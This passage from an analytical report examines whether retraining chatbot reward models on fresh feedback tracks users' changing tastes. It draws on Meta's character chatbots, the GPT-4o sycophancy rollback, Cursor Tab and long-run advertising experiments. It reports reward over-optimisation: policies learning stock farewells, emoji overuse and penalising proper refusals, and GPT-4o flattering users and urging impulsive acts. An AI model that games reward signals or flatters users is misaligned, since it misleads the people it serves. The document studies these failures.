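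To measure how much adaptation contributes to the improvement from refreshing a reward model, a developer could have long-term users and similar people who are new to the system compare the same new answers. It would train one reward model on each group's choices, using the same number of comparisons and the same procedure, and then train a policy on each reward model. Suppose long-term users rate the old policy at 60, the policy refreshed with newcomers' choices at 68 and the policy refreshed with their own choices at 70. Then 8 of the 10 points of improvement did not require anyone to have adapted. If both refreshed policies scored 70, the long-term users' adaptation would not have changed which policy served them best. They might still have grown equally tired of every answer, since comparisons would not show that.

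## Records from deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots routinely retrain them on new reactions from users, and a few have published the results. These accounts combine real users with real retraining, which neither the trials nor the simulations did. But the companies were trying to improve a product, so they often changed the data, the features and the training method at the same time. None of the companies reports asking the same users about the same answers twice.

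### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The most detailed account is *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026. On Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, people can create AI characters and chat with them for company or entertainment. Meta built seven versions of the underlying language model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by April 2025.

In each round, Meta logged conversations with the latest model, removed private or unsafe material, and selected a varied sample in which no character made up more than 3 per cent. Trained annotators then compared alternative replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta added these choices to the earlier ones and trained new reward models on all of them. It used the reward models first to pick good replies for the policy to imitate, and then to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran an A/B test, randomly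 assigning users to the new version or the current one and comparing the two groups over seven days.

The tests measured breadth, the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and depth, the amount of engagement among users who engage at least once. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both measures. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent, and version 14 raised them by 8.8 and 11.2 per cent.

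Fresh judgments cannot account for all of the improvement. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7 per cent in a separate test. Version 10, which began sending images unprompted and included other changes, gained another 2.1 per cent. A new reinforcement learning algorithm added 1.5 per cent. The most direct test of refreshing data compared two training runs that started from the same model. One used prompts from conversations with the latest version, and the other used prompts from conversations with older versions. The fresh prompts produced 10.6 per cent more depth and 1.6 per cent more breadth. But that comparison refreshed only the conversations, so a developer could have had the same benefit with a frozen reward model.

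### Reward models that fail on next month's data

*CharacterFlywheel* also reports how well successive reward models predicted the annotators' choices, including choices from later months. Each model was trained on all the data up to its date. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
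| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

These figures come from annotators who read finished conversations and judged the last reply. Prediction was harder when annotators themselves chatted with the characters. The September model scored 60.8 per cent on its own batch and 50.3, 50.0 and 51.3 per cent on the next three.

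The timing of the accuracy drop in the first row counts against habituation, in which people tire of what they used to like. The reward model frozen in September lost 15 points of accuracy in the 25 days between the first two batches, which left it little better than guessing by October. Its accuracy then stayed level for ten weeks, whereas growing boredom should have made it fall further.

The October model, whose training data included the October choices, scored 55.7 per cent on the November batch and 55.5 per cent on the December batch, no better than the September model. If tastes had changed quickly in early October and then settled, it should have predicted the later choices well. Instead, each batch seems to have differed from all the earlier ones, including the one just before it.

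The bottom row also fits poorly with a change in annotators' taste. The December model scored 74.2 per cent on the September batch, which was part of its training data. This result measures fit rather than prediction, but it shows that one model could fit both the old choices and the new ones. If annotators had reversed their judgments of the same kinds of reply, improving the fit to December should have worsened the fit to September. The evidence is limited, because the replies in each batch may have been distinctive enough for the model to learn a separate rule for each.

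The judgments also came from trained annotators rather than users, so any change in taste would be the annotators'. Meta kept the annotators' guidelines nearly constant and says this is why the batches were compatible.

A change in the replies is the more likely explanation. Each round drew on new conversations and a changing pool of models, and Meta revised some of the annotators' questions as it added features such as images. Suppose that in September many of the losing replies refused a harmless request. The reward model would learn to penalise refusals. Once the policy rarely refused, both replies in a pair would be cooperative, and annotators would choose between them on humour or tact. The reward model would have learned little about those qualities, so its accuracy would drop at once even though nobody's taste had changed.

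Giving the September pairs to the December annotators would settle the question. Pairs with clear winners would work best, as another of Meta's experiments shows. Three annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers compared reward models before and after training on those labels. The best training method raised accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 per cent when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label, but from 66.8 to 71.0 per cent on pairs where all three annotators agreed. If single labels are noisy enough to hide most of the effect of training, they could also hide a modest change in taste.

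### The version that failed

Version 12 is a case of over-optimisation in a live product. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored Version 12's replies above those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time, while most successful versions had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, Version 12's win rate was only 43.7 per cent. In the A/B test, breadth rose by 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta concluded that training had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably. The company now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning and aims for about 60 per cent.

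The share of replies with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. Since version 11 was a great success and version 12 was not, users might have enjoyed the emojis at first and then tired of them. The published results cannot rule this out. The A/B test compared version 12 with the previous version among users with similar histories, so it shows that version 12 was less engaging for those users, but not whether it would have been for newcomers. Meta could check by separating people who joined during the test from long-standing users. If the newcomers also engaged less with version 12, getting used to version 11 could not be the reason.

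After version 12, Meta changed the annotation guidelines and training data mix to reduce emojis, and later versions used fewer. *CharacterFlywheel* cites this episode, along with a similar rise and fall in needless refusals, as evidence that the process corrects itself, and calls it "fundamentally stable and convergent".

That claim goes further than the evidence. Staff noticed the problem and changed the instructions only because someone had chosen to count emojis. If users tired of a feature that nobody tracked, nothing in the cycle would guarantee a correction. By version 15, the share of replies with emojis was still more than three times its level in version 1, and the share with a positive tone had risen from about 45 to 60 per cent. Some of that rise may be an improvement. A single series of 15 versions cannot show whether it had levelled off, or whether long-term users had come to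 want more cheerfulness than newcomers did.

### Mannerisms that grow without anyone wanting them

An experiment by Meta on emojis makes such trends harder to interpret. Researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so the policy could gain nothing directly from using them. Over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply. The team attributes the rise to the language model imitating earlier turns of the conversation, which already contained emojis. The reward model may also have favoured an excited tone that tends to come with emojis.

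If imitation is the cause, fresh data can spread a mannerism. The prompts in each round include replies from the latest version, so the next version trains on whatever that version overuses. To an outside observer, this would look like escalation, even though people had not grown used to the mannerism and the reward model could not detect it. Meta now cleans the prompts as well as checking the reward model.

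Stock phrases caused similar trouble. "OMG" appeared in 4.1 per cent of replies, "LOL" in 3.3 per cent and "mind blown" in 3.2 per cent. Someone who received 50 replies a day would see "OMG" about twice a day. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot account for how often the person has already seen a phrase. Meta asked its annotators to mark phrases that recurred across conversations, but annotators who see one conversation at a time can recognise such a phrase only if they have seen it before. The team then wrote a program to remove overused phrases from the training data, which cut them by 60 per cent in live conversations. Such a rule limits repetition directly, and it works whether people have tired of the phrase or disliked it from the start.

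### What a seven-day test misses

All the published gains come from one-week comparisons. In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, the gap in engagement averaged about 10 points over the first five sessions but was 4 points at the end of the month. A week is long enough to detect a version that people dislike at once, but too short to detect most of the adaptation in that trial.

The problem grows when a developer combines the results of successive tests. Each test compares users who have just received a new version with users who have had the old one for weeks, so part of the gain may come from novelty. Suppose eight versions in a row each gain 5 per cent in their first week but keep a gain of only 2 per cent. Multiplying the first-week results gives a total gain of 48 per cent, while the lasting gain is 17 per cent. Meta's chart shows cumulative engagement rising steadily over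 the nine months after launch, but *CharacterFlywheel* acknowledges that model updates did not cause all of the rise.

Departures can also distort the depth measure, because it leaves out everyone who stops engaging. If 50 users send ten messages each and 50 send two, the average is six. If 20 of the light users then leave, the average rises to seven, although the total number of messages falls. Breadth would also fall in that case. Both measures rose in Meta's successful tests, so departures during the week do not explain the gains. Over many months, though, the tests have the problem described earlier, because they no longer count people who tire of a chatbot and leave.

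### Training on users' own reactions

A different team at Meta used reactions from users themselves, rather than from annotators standing in for them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked on the Meta AI chatbot, where people can press on an answer and add a heart. They trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether an answer would get a heart. Only about one answer in a thousand does, so they raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent.

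Before using the scores for training, they tested how well the scores predicted changes in the rate of hearts. They computed the average score of each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in past A/B tests. This looks much better than the 57 per cent accuracy of Meta's September reward model, partly because the task is easier. A reward model can often misjudge single answers and still rank whole versions well, since many of its errors cancel out over 10,000 prompts.

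The correlation is also weak evidence about adaptation. An A/B test, like a pairwise comparison, does not detect a general loss of interest, because the loss affects both groups. The researchers also compared the scores with tests that had already taken place, so they were not making a forecast.

They then trained three policies that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per policy, a moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a heavier weight raised it by 28 per cent, from about 1 per thousand answers to roughly 1.28. The answers also became more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model had learned to give lower scores to proper refusals, because people seldom add a heart to a refusal.

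When Han and colleagues optimised too hard against their reward model, the policy began to end its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!". People often add a heart as they close a friendly conversation, so the reward model scored farewells highly. A farewell that earns a heart once would soon irritate users if it ended every answer. But the error was there from the beginning, because the hearts had marked the end of a pleasant conversation and the policy learned to imitate only the ending.

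The team behind the AI characters found the same bias in thumbs-up reactions but drew a different conclusion. Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking or flattering them, and not to react to useful clarifying questions. Approval rates also varied so much between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model could score well by recognising the activity. After version 12 failed, the team did not train the policy directly on these reactions. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and used those predictions only to help choose which candidate replies the policy would imitate.

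Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with continued use. Among new users, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, after allowing for how much people had used the chatbot that day. But people who like a chatbot immediately will both add hearts and come back, so the figure does not show that getting users to add more hearts would keep more of them.

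### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure with users' reactions. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot strikingly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

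The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

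OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave an explanation that sounds like audience adaptation. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account, published four days after the rollback began, puts more emphasis on the balance of reward signals and the lack of a test for sycophancy.

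The timing makes habituation an unlikely cause. OpenAI acted within three days of the full release, while the changes in the four-week trial took weeks to build up. In the three-week trial of a sycophantic chatbot, people still rated it above a neutral one at the end. A simpler explanation is that users give a thumbs-up to one answer at a time. A compliment that is pleasant in one answer can seem insincere once the chatbot has praised everything else, and a user can notice this in an afternoon. The people who objected may also have been different from those who liked the update in the test. Deciding between these explanations would require ratings from the same users over time, which OpenAI has not published.

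New reactions from real users helped to make the model sycophantic. The older reward signal, which OpenAI credits with restraining sycophancy, was better in this respect. This does not show that frozen reward models are safer in general, because the update changed who was judging and what they were judging, as well as when.

9to5Mac (2025) reported in August that OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT by whether people came back rather than by how long they stayed in a session. Return visits would help detect a version that drove people away, but they would be less useful for detecting a sycophantic one, since participants in the four-week trial sometimes liked a chatbot less while wanting it more. Experts told Fortune (2025) after the rollback that sycophancy had no easy fix and was a problem for the whole industry.

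### Retraining every two hours

Cursor, a code editor, has the fastest published training loop. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on whether programmers accept its suggestions. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the reactions it needs for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

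There is no separate reward model to go out of date, because each decision supplies the reward. In a simplified example from the post, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The policy does best by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and possible further edits.

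The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions for the same amount of work therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they would have rejected.

Tab avoids several problems that chatbots have. A programmer who accepts a wrong edit usually has to fix it, so acceptance is better evidence of correctness than a heart on a friendly answer. But if the suggestions are usually right, programmers may start accepting them with less care, and training would then reward suggestions that look right at a glance. This shift would be hard to see from one version to the next, because habits barely change in two hours, but it could add up over hundreds of rounds. The published figures compare one model with its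 predecessor and do not follow a fixed group of programmers over time.

| System | Whose reactions | Time per round | Reported gain | Reported problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters | Trained annotators, with users' reactions in a minor role | About a month | 7 of 8 versions raised engagement | Version 12 lowered depth by 2.9% |
| Meta AI | Users who add hearts | 1 to 2 days of policy training, with one round tested live | 28% more hearts | Stock farewells, less helpful and less safe answers |
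| Cursor Tab | Programmers who accept or reject edits | 1.5 to 2 hours | 28% higher acceptance rate, 21% fewer suggestions | None |

### Complaints about style

In early 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, ChatGPT users complained on Reddit that the chatbot kept telling them to take a breath or stop spiralling when they only wanted information. Some felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI released a new model in response on 3 March. In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the tone of the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could feel "cringe", and said that the new one made fewer unwarranted assumptions about people's feelings.

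Such complaints may arise because heavy use makes an acceptable mannerism grating, or because the writing was poor from the start. The second explanation fits this case quite well. Entrepreneur quotes one complaint that nobody has ever calmed down because someone told them to, which is as true the first time as the fiftieth. A person who asks for a fact and gets reassurance has reason to be annoyed immediately.

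Repetition has more to do with complaints about how ChatGPT ends its answers. In PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (March 2026), a writer who had returned to ChatGPT after months with its rivals was relieved that it no longer closed with questions such as "Would you like to know more?" Another journalist, in TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, complained that since the latest releases it had ended almost every answer with a list of further things it could explain. One such offer might be helpful, but the regularity annoyed the journalist. TechRound reported that OpenAI released another update in mid-March to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", including endings that begin "If you want…".

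These endings were not new. In OpenAI's announcement of 3 March, the sample answers about baseball from the older and new models both close with an offer that begins "If you want". Some of the reassurance also remained. OpenAI praised GPT-5.3 Instant for dropping the line "you're not broken" from an answer about dating in San Francisco, but the new answer still tells the user that the difficulty is "Not a personal failure."

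The two explanations imply different results from retraining. If a style is simply poor, either the original raters missed the fault or the policy exaggerated something they liked in small amounts, and one good round of new ratings could fix it permanently. If people tire of any style they see too often, they will tire of the replacement too, and the developer will face the cycling described earlier. The two could also combine, with readers learning to associate a phrase with careless machine-written text and then disliking it wherever it appears, even the first time a new chatbot uses it.

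Comparing newcomers with heavy users in the repeated-rating test could separate these possibilities. If newcomers disliked a passage on first reading, the passage itself would be poor. If they liked one passage but disliked the tenth in the same sitting, the problem would be repetition, which a developer could fix by adding variety, without waiting for months of data. The results would point to long exposure only if heavy users alone disliked the passages. Complaints in the press and on social media cannot replace this comparison, because they come mostly from heavy users and people who were never annoyed have no reason to write.

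The changes to ChatGPT could reflect either cycling tastes or a divided audience. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable model in April 2025. In August it introduced GPT-5, which many users found cold, and soon made it warmer, as BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reported. By early 2026 users were complaining about too much emotional reassurance, and the company toned it down. A divided audience could produce this sequence without anyone's taste changing. Suppose that 30 per cent of users want a warm chatbot, 30 per cent want a cool one and the rest do not mind. Either style will displease 30 per cent of users, and a company that responds to the loudest complaints will keep alternating between the two. Not everyone disliked the colder GPT-5; BGR's writer, a long-time user, had no objection to it. Cycling here means that the same people change sides, and the published reports do not follow individuals.

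### Attachment to a discontinued model

Many users also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and OpenAI then restored the older model for paying users. It withdrew GPT-4o from developers in February 2026, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. Under the hashtag #keep4o, users described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests that research on attachment to companion chatbots would explain the protests as grief.

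*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English that partly support this. One Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and reported crying all morning. Others had more practical complaints, for example that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) counted such reasons in 1,482 posts. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o and 13 per cent a practical dependence on it. Both figures include the 6 per cent that expressed both, so about two thirds of the posts expressed neither. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that, of about 57,000 classifiable posts, 15 per cent were about people's experiences with GPT-4o and another 15 per cent were about how OpenAI had treated its users. Some of the anger was therefore about the company's conduct and might have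 followed the removal of any popular feature.

These users showed attachment, the opposite of habituation. After months with one style, they valued it more than an alternative that OpenAI considered better. Mere exposure predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if the protesters had loved GPT-4o from the first day. No one appears to have measured how much they liked it at the beginning. People who had tired of GPT-4o would have had no reason to join a campaign to save it, so the posts cannot show how the average user's opinion changed.

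The practical complaints suggest that retraining can harm users in a way that ratings of single answers don't measure. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around them, and whose effort became worthless when the model was replaced. For them, a new model could be a loss even if it wrote better answers. Newcomers would have no such effort to lose, so they might prefer a refreshed policy that long-term users reject, even if both groups had identical tastes in writing. OpenAI seems to have recognized this problem, as it said when announcing GPT-5.3 Instant that it was trying to keep ChatGPT's personality more consistent between updates.

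## Long-run measurements from advertising and online experiments

Chatbot companies keep changing their systems while users are getting used to them, so either could explain a change in users' reactions. Websites that sell advertising have the same problem. If people click on fewer ads in June than in March, the ads may have got worse, or people may have learned to ignore them. Researchers at web companies have published ways to separate the two effects, along with results from experiments that ran for months or years.

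### Google's study of attention to ads

Putting more ads on a search page brings in more clicks at first. Over the following months, people may become less inclined to click on ads (ads blindness) or more inclined (ads sightedness). *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured these changes.

Google's researchers began with an ordinary A/B test, which usually lasted about three months. One group saw the usual ads (A) and the other saw a changed version (B). Google identified people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, and kept each cookie in the same group throughout. The researchers then showed A to both groups. Because both groups now saw the same system, any remaining difference in clicks came from what people had learned during the test. The researchers had also made a similar comparison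 before the test to check that the groups started out alike.

Tracking the gap between A and B during the test would not have been enough to measure the learned effect, because the immediate effect of B also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The learned effect is often much smaller than the immediate effect, so even slight variations can hide it. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these variations with a statistical model.

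Comparing the groups afterwards gives no result until the test is over. To track learning during the test, the researchers added a group that saw B for only one day. They drew a new group each day from a large pool of people who almost always saw A. Any difference between this group's clicks and those of people who had seen B all along was the learned effect so far.

In this invented example, B has extra ads, and the figures are clicks per 100 searches.

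| Ads shown now | After three months of usual ads | After three months of extra ads |
|---|---|---|
| Usual ads | 10 | 9.5 |
| Extra ads | 12 | 11.4 |

The comparison after the test uses the top row, and the daily comparison uses the bottom row. Both show that people have become 5 per cent less likely to click. An ordinary A/B test would compare 10 with 12 at the start and 10 with 11.4 at the end, so it would show that the gain shrank but not why. If the learned drop exceeded about 17 per cent, the extra ads would bring in fewer clicks than the usual ones.

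Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a curve that was steep at first and then flattened:

learned effect after t weeks = final effect × (1 − exp(−k × t))

The same learning rate, k, fitted all ten changes reasonably well. If half of the learning took four weeks, for example, a one-week test would capture 16 per cent of the final effect and a three-month test about 90 per cent.

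The learned effects were strong on smartphones. Over two years, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. In 2011 the company had also changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after they click.

The accompanying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), found that what people learned about ads depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, measured by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it led to. People who had clicked on useless ads learned that ads were not worth clicking. This kind of audience adaptation doesn't look like boredom, because people's later reactions were better informed than their first ones. The closest parallel in a chatbot is a user who discovers that its confident answers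 are often wrong. Collecting new judgments from such users would replace naive judgments with better ones.

Google's results are less informative about a chatbot's tone. The researchers could predict the effect of many changes from measures of ad quality, but they found changes to the look and layout of the page much harder to understand. Changes in tone are probably more like changes in look and layout. The researchers also had only a few long studies to work from, and several of these tested similar changes.

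### Early gains that fade

In A/B testing, a novelty effect is an early gain that shrinks as people get used to a feature. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from the Microsoft News home page. For some visitors, Microsoft replaced a button that opened Outlook.com, its email website, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7 per cent, clicks on the button by 28 per cent and clicks on the button next to it by 27 per cent.

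The extra clicks on the button then fell quickly each day. The researchers believe people clicked because they expected the email website, tried again when the wrong program opened, and tested the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users. A system trained on clicks from the first days would have learned to make changes that confuse people.

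The fading was less obvious in total clicks. The effect was statistically significant on the first day, not significant on the next few, and significant again on the last. Some of this fluctuation came from visitors entering the experiment on different dates. Grouping people by days of exposure makes the decline easier to see, but the people with the most days are also the most active users, who may react differently anyway.

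Sadeghi and colleagues therefore used the same subtraction as the repeated-rating test, comparing the change in clicks among visitors with the new button to the change among those with the old one. They split each visitor's time in the experiment into two halves and found a significant decline in total clicks (p = 0.0083). But the visitors were reacting to a live page rather than stored outputs, so if a feature works better at weekends than on weekdays, the subtraction counts that difference as learning. Google's method avoids this error but divides people among more groups, which makes each estimate noisier. In a 14-day simulation where the true rate of decay was 0.333, the subtraction gave 0.339 with a standard error of 0.05, while a version of Google's method with 14 groups gave 0.581 with a standard error of 2.1.

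In another of their examples, an updated Microsoft application showed some people a special page about what had changed, while others saw the regular page with a small notification. Each group had about 300,000 people. The special page reduced views of the regular page by 5.1 per cent over the first three days, but the reported reduction was 1.5 per cent for the second week and 1.2 per cent for the third, neither statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues count this fading as user learning, but the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated application. After that, both groups saw the same thing, so the effect would have faded even if nobody had learned anything.

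### How long adaptation takes

Most learning appears to happen early in Google's curves, but an experiment on the Chinese messaging service WeChat showed a later change. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* describes how WeChat added a panel of trending topics to the search box for half of 3.6 million users and measured how many days per week people searched. For seven weeks the effect fluctuated with no clear downward trend. After the eighth week it declined steadily, and by the end of the 20-week test WeChat had decided not to launch the panel. The researchers suspect a long-lasting novelty effect, but each group kept the same version throughout, so the data cannot rule out that the topics became less interesting.

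A four-week trial would have missed that decline completely. In another WeChat experiment, with 1.3 million users, the company added shortcuts to small apps that people had recently used. The effect rose sharply for two weeks, then stayed roughly level for the remaining five. Projecting the early average forwards would have overestimated the value of the trending topics and underestimated that of the shortcuts.

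Different reactions from the same audience can also settle at different speeds. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023) varied the number of ads per hour for more than seven million users of Pandora, a music-streaming service, over 18 months. The effect on paid subscriptions stabilised in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. If chatbots are similar, a developer who waits for ratings to settle before retraining may still retrain before the full effect on usage appears.

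*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice published in August, reports similar delays. In another Pandora experiment, the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. YouTube found that more varied recommendations on its home page increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and that this gain grew over more than four months. This gives some support to the idea that variety within one system keeps its appeal longer than a single style.

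Yet the practitioners who wrote the review broadly agreed that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than the same outcome measured early. They mostly judged predictors by whether the early and late results led to the same decision, for example by having the same sign. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots would pass that test for engagement, because the warm style was ahead at both the start and the end, even though its lead shrank by more than half.

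Strong doses may also have effects that keep growing when those of mild doses do not. In a test of search advertising, *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) found that daily engagement was lower at each heavier level of advertising, but kept falling significantly only at the most extreme levels. The control group showed no trend. If reactions to a chatbot's warmth followed the same pattern, the straight-line assumption in the month-long trial would understate how fast people tired of the warmest version.

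### Ten exposures to one advertisement

Most web experiments vary how many ads people see, while laboratory studies have shown people the same ad repeatedly. Schmidt and Eisend combined the laboratory results in a meta-analysis, *Advertising Repetition* (2015), and found that people's attitudes were most favourable at about ten exposures. Recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth exposure.

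A reward model trained on first reactions would therefore underestimate how much people like an ad by the tenth exposure and could overestimate how much they like it by the fiftieth. If attitudes rise and then fall, a researcher who measures them only at the first and last exposures might find no change and wrongly conclude that people did not adapt.

Someone who saw a chatbot's stock phrase twice a day would reach ten exposures in five days, but the peak for a phrase could come much earlier or later. A phrase turns up in a new conversation each time, so people may notice the repetition less than they would with an ad, which repeats word for word. But a phrase such as "great question" implies that the chatbot has judged that particular question, and each repetition makes this harder to believe. The meta-analysis is better support for measuring reactions at several levels of exposure than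 for assuming that the peak for chatbots comes at any particular number.

### Clicks, ratings and people who leave

A click records what someone did, which may not be what they wanted to do. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, point out that a search engine with worse results gets more searches at first, because people have to try again. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a bug that displayed a blank page and greatly increased page views as people kept refreshing it. The number of messages people send to a chatbot could mislead in the same way, since a user who gets a poor answer may have to ask again. People judge quality more directly when they give ratings, but ratings can also change if people start using the scale differently, a problem that clicks don't have.

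Search ads are also separate from the results that most people come for, so people can learn to ignore the ads and keep searching. A chatbot's manner is part of every answer, so someone who tires of it can't ignore it as easily and may have to ask for a different style or leave.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, show how users leaving can hide a loss. They took two weeks of click records from 41,768 users and simulated adding ads between streams, which briefly raised clicks but made some users leave. In the first week, the average effect on clicks was +0.32. The estimated long-run effect was +0.02 on clicks per remaining user, but −0.70 on the total clicks a user would make before leaving. The researchers chose the departure rate themselves, so the simulation shows only that such a loss is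 possible.

### Giving two groups of users the same chatbot

A developer could run Google's comparison on chatbots by randomly assigning users to a warm version or a plain one for three months, then giving everyone the same version. Any difference between the two groups' ratings would then reflect how the earlier version had changed them. A better design would split each group again and give one half the warm version and the other half the plain one, as in this invented example with ratings out of 100.

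| Version used now | After three months of warm | After three months of plain |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 62 | 69 |
| Plain | 66 | 63 |

In the advertising example, one row was enough because experience reduced people's clicks by the same percentage whichever ads they saw afterwards. Here the rows differ, because people used to the warm version prefer the plain one by 4 points, while people used to the plain version prefer the warm one by 6. If the developer retrained a separate system on each group's ratings, both groups would switch styles, which could be the start of cycling. If each group instead preferred the version it was used to, retraining would produce lock-in. The bottom row alone would show only that former users of the warm version rate the plain one 3 points higher than the other group does, which could mean that they rate everything more generously.

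Some of these differences may come from the switch itself. People who have just lost a familiar chatbot may rate the new one lower for a few days, or enjoy the change. Those reactions should fade quickly, but users will also start adapting to the new version, so waiting too long would erase the effect that the developer wants to measure. Daily ratings over two or three weeks would show how much the measured difference depends on timing. Google's one-day exposure to a different version would be harder to interpret with a chatbot, since users would probably notice the sudden change in how it talks.

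The two groups also have to receive the same treatment at the end, which is harder to arrange with a chatbot than with ads. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, its answers will reflect the three months each user spent with one version or the other. Even if its memory is cleared, the two groups may have learned to write different prompts. Having both groups also rate the same set of stored answers would show whether their tastes differ or only their conversations do. The developer should also count the people who left each group and, if possible, pay some of them to rate the stored answers.

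Companies already carry out part of this design whenever an A/B test ends and everyone receives the winning version. They could compare the former groups over the following weeks with almost no extra effort, but if the groups' exposure differed by only seven days, as in Meta's tests, there would probably be little to detect. Keeping a small random group on the old version for several months would leave more to detect.

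Some platforms already keep a holdout group away from all new features to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period, as Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. With a chatbot, a holdout group would show how much of the gain from a series of updates had lasted. Once the company moved this group to the current version, comparing its ratings with those of users who had received the updates all along would show how much the updates had changed people's tastes.

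Neither the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots nor the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots ended by giving all participants the same version. Kirk and colleagues controlled warmth with a steering vector, so they could have added a week with every participant's chatbot set to the same strength.

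## Choosing which reactions to train on

Comparing people who have used different versions of a chatbot can show how each version changed their tastes, but not which tastes the next version should serve. A frozen reward model favours the tastes people had before they used the system for long, while a refreshed one favours tastes the system has since influenced. Giving recent preference comparisons more weight than old ones only changes how much each set of tastes counts.

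### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this choice into mathematical form. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, and one fixed formula sets all the rewards. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgments, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can change θ, and each θ has its own reward formula:

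(situation, θ, action) → (next situation, next θ)

reward = R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. The definition doesn't specify which one to use. It could be the person's θ today, their θ a year ago, or the θ they would have had without the system. Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach.

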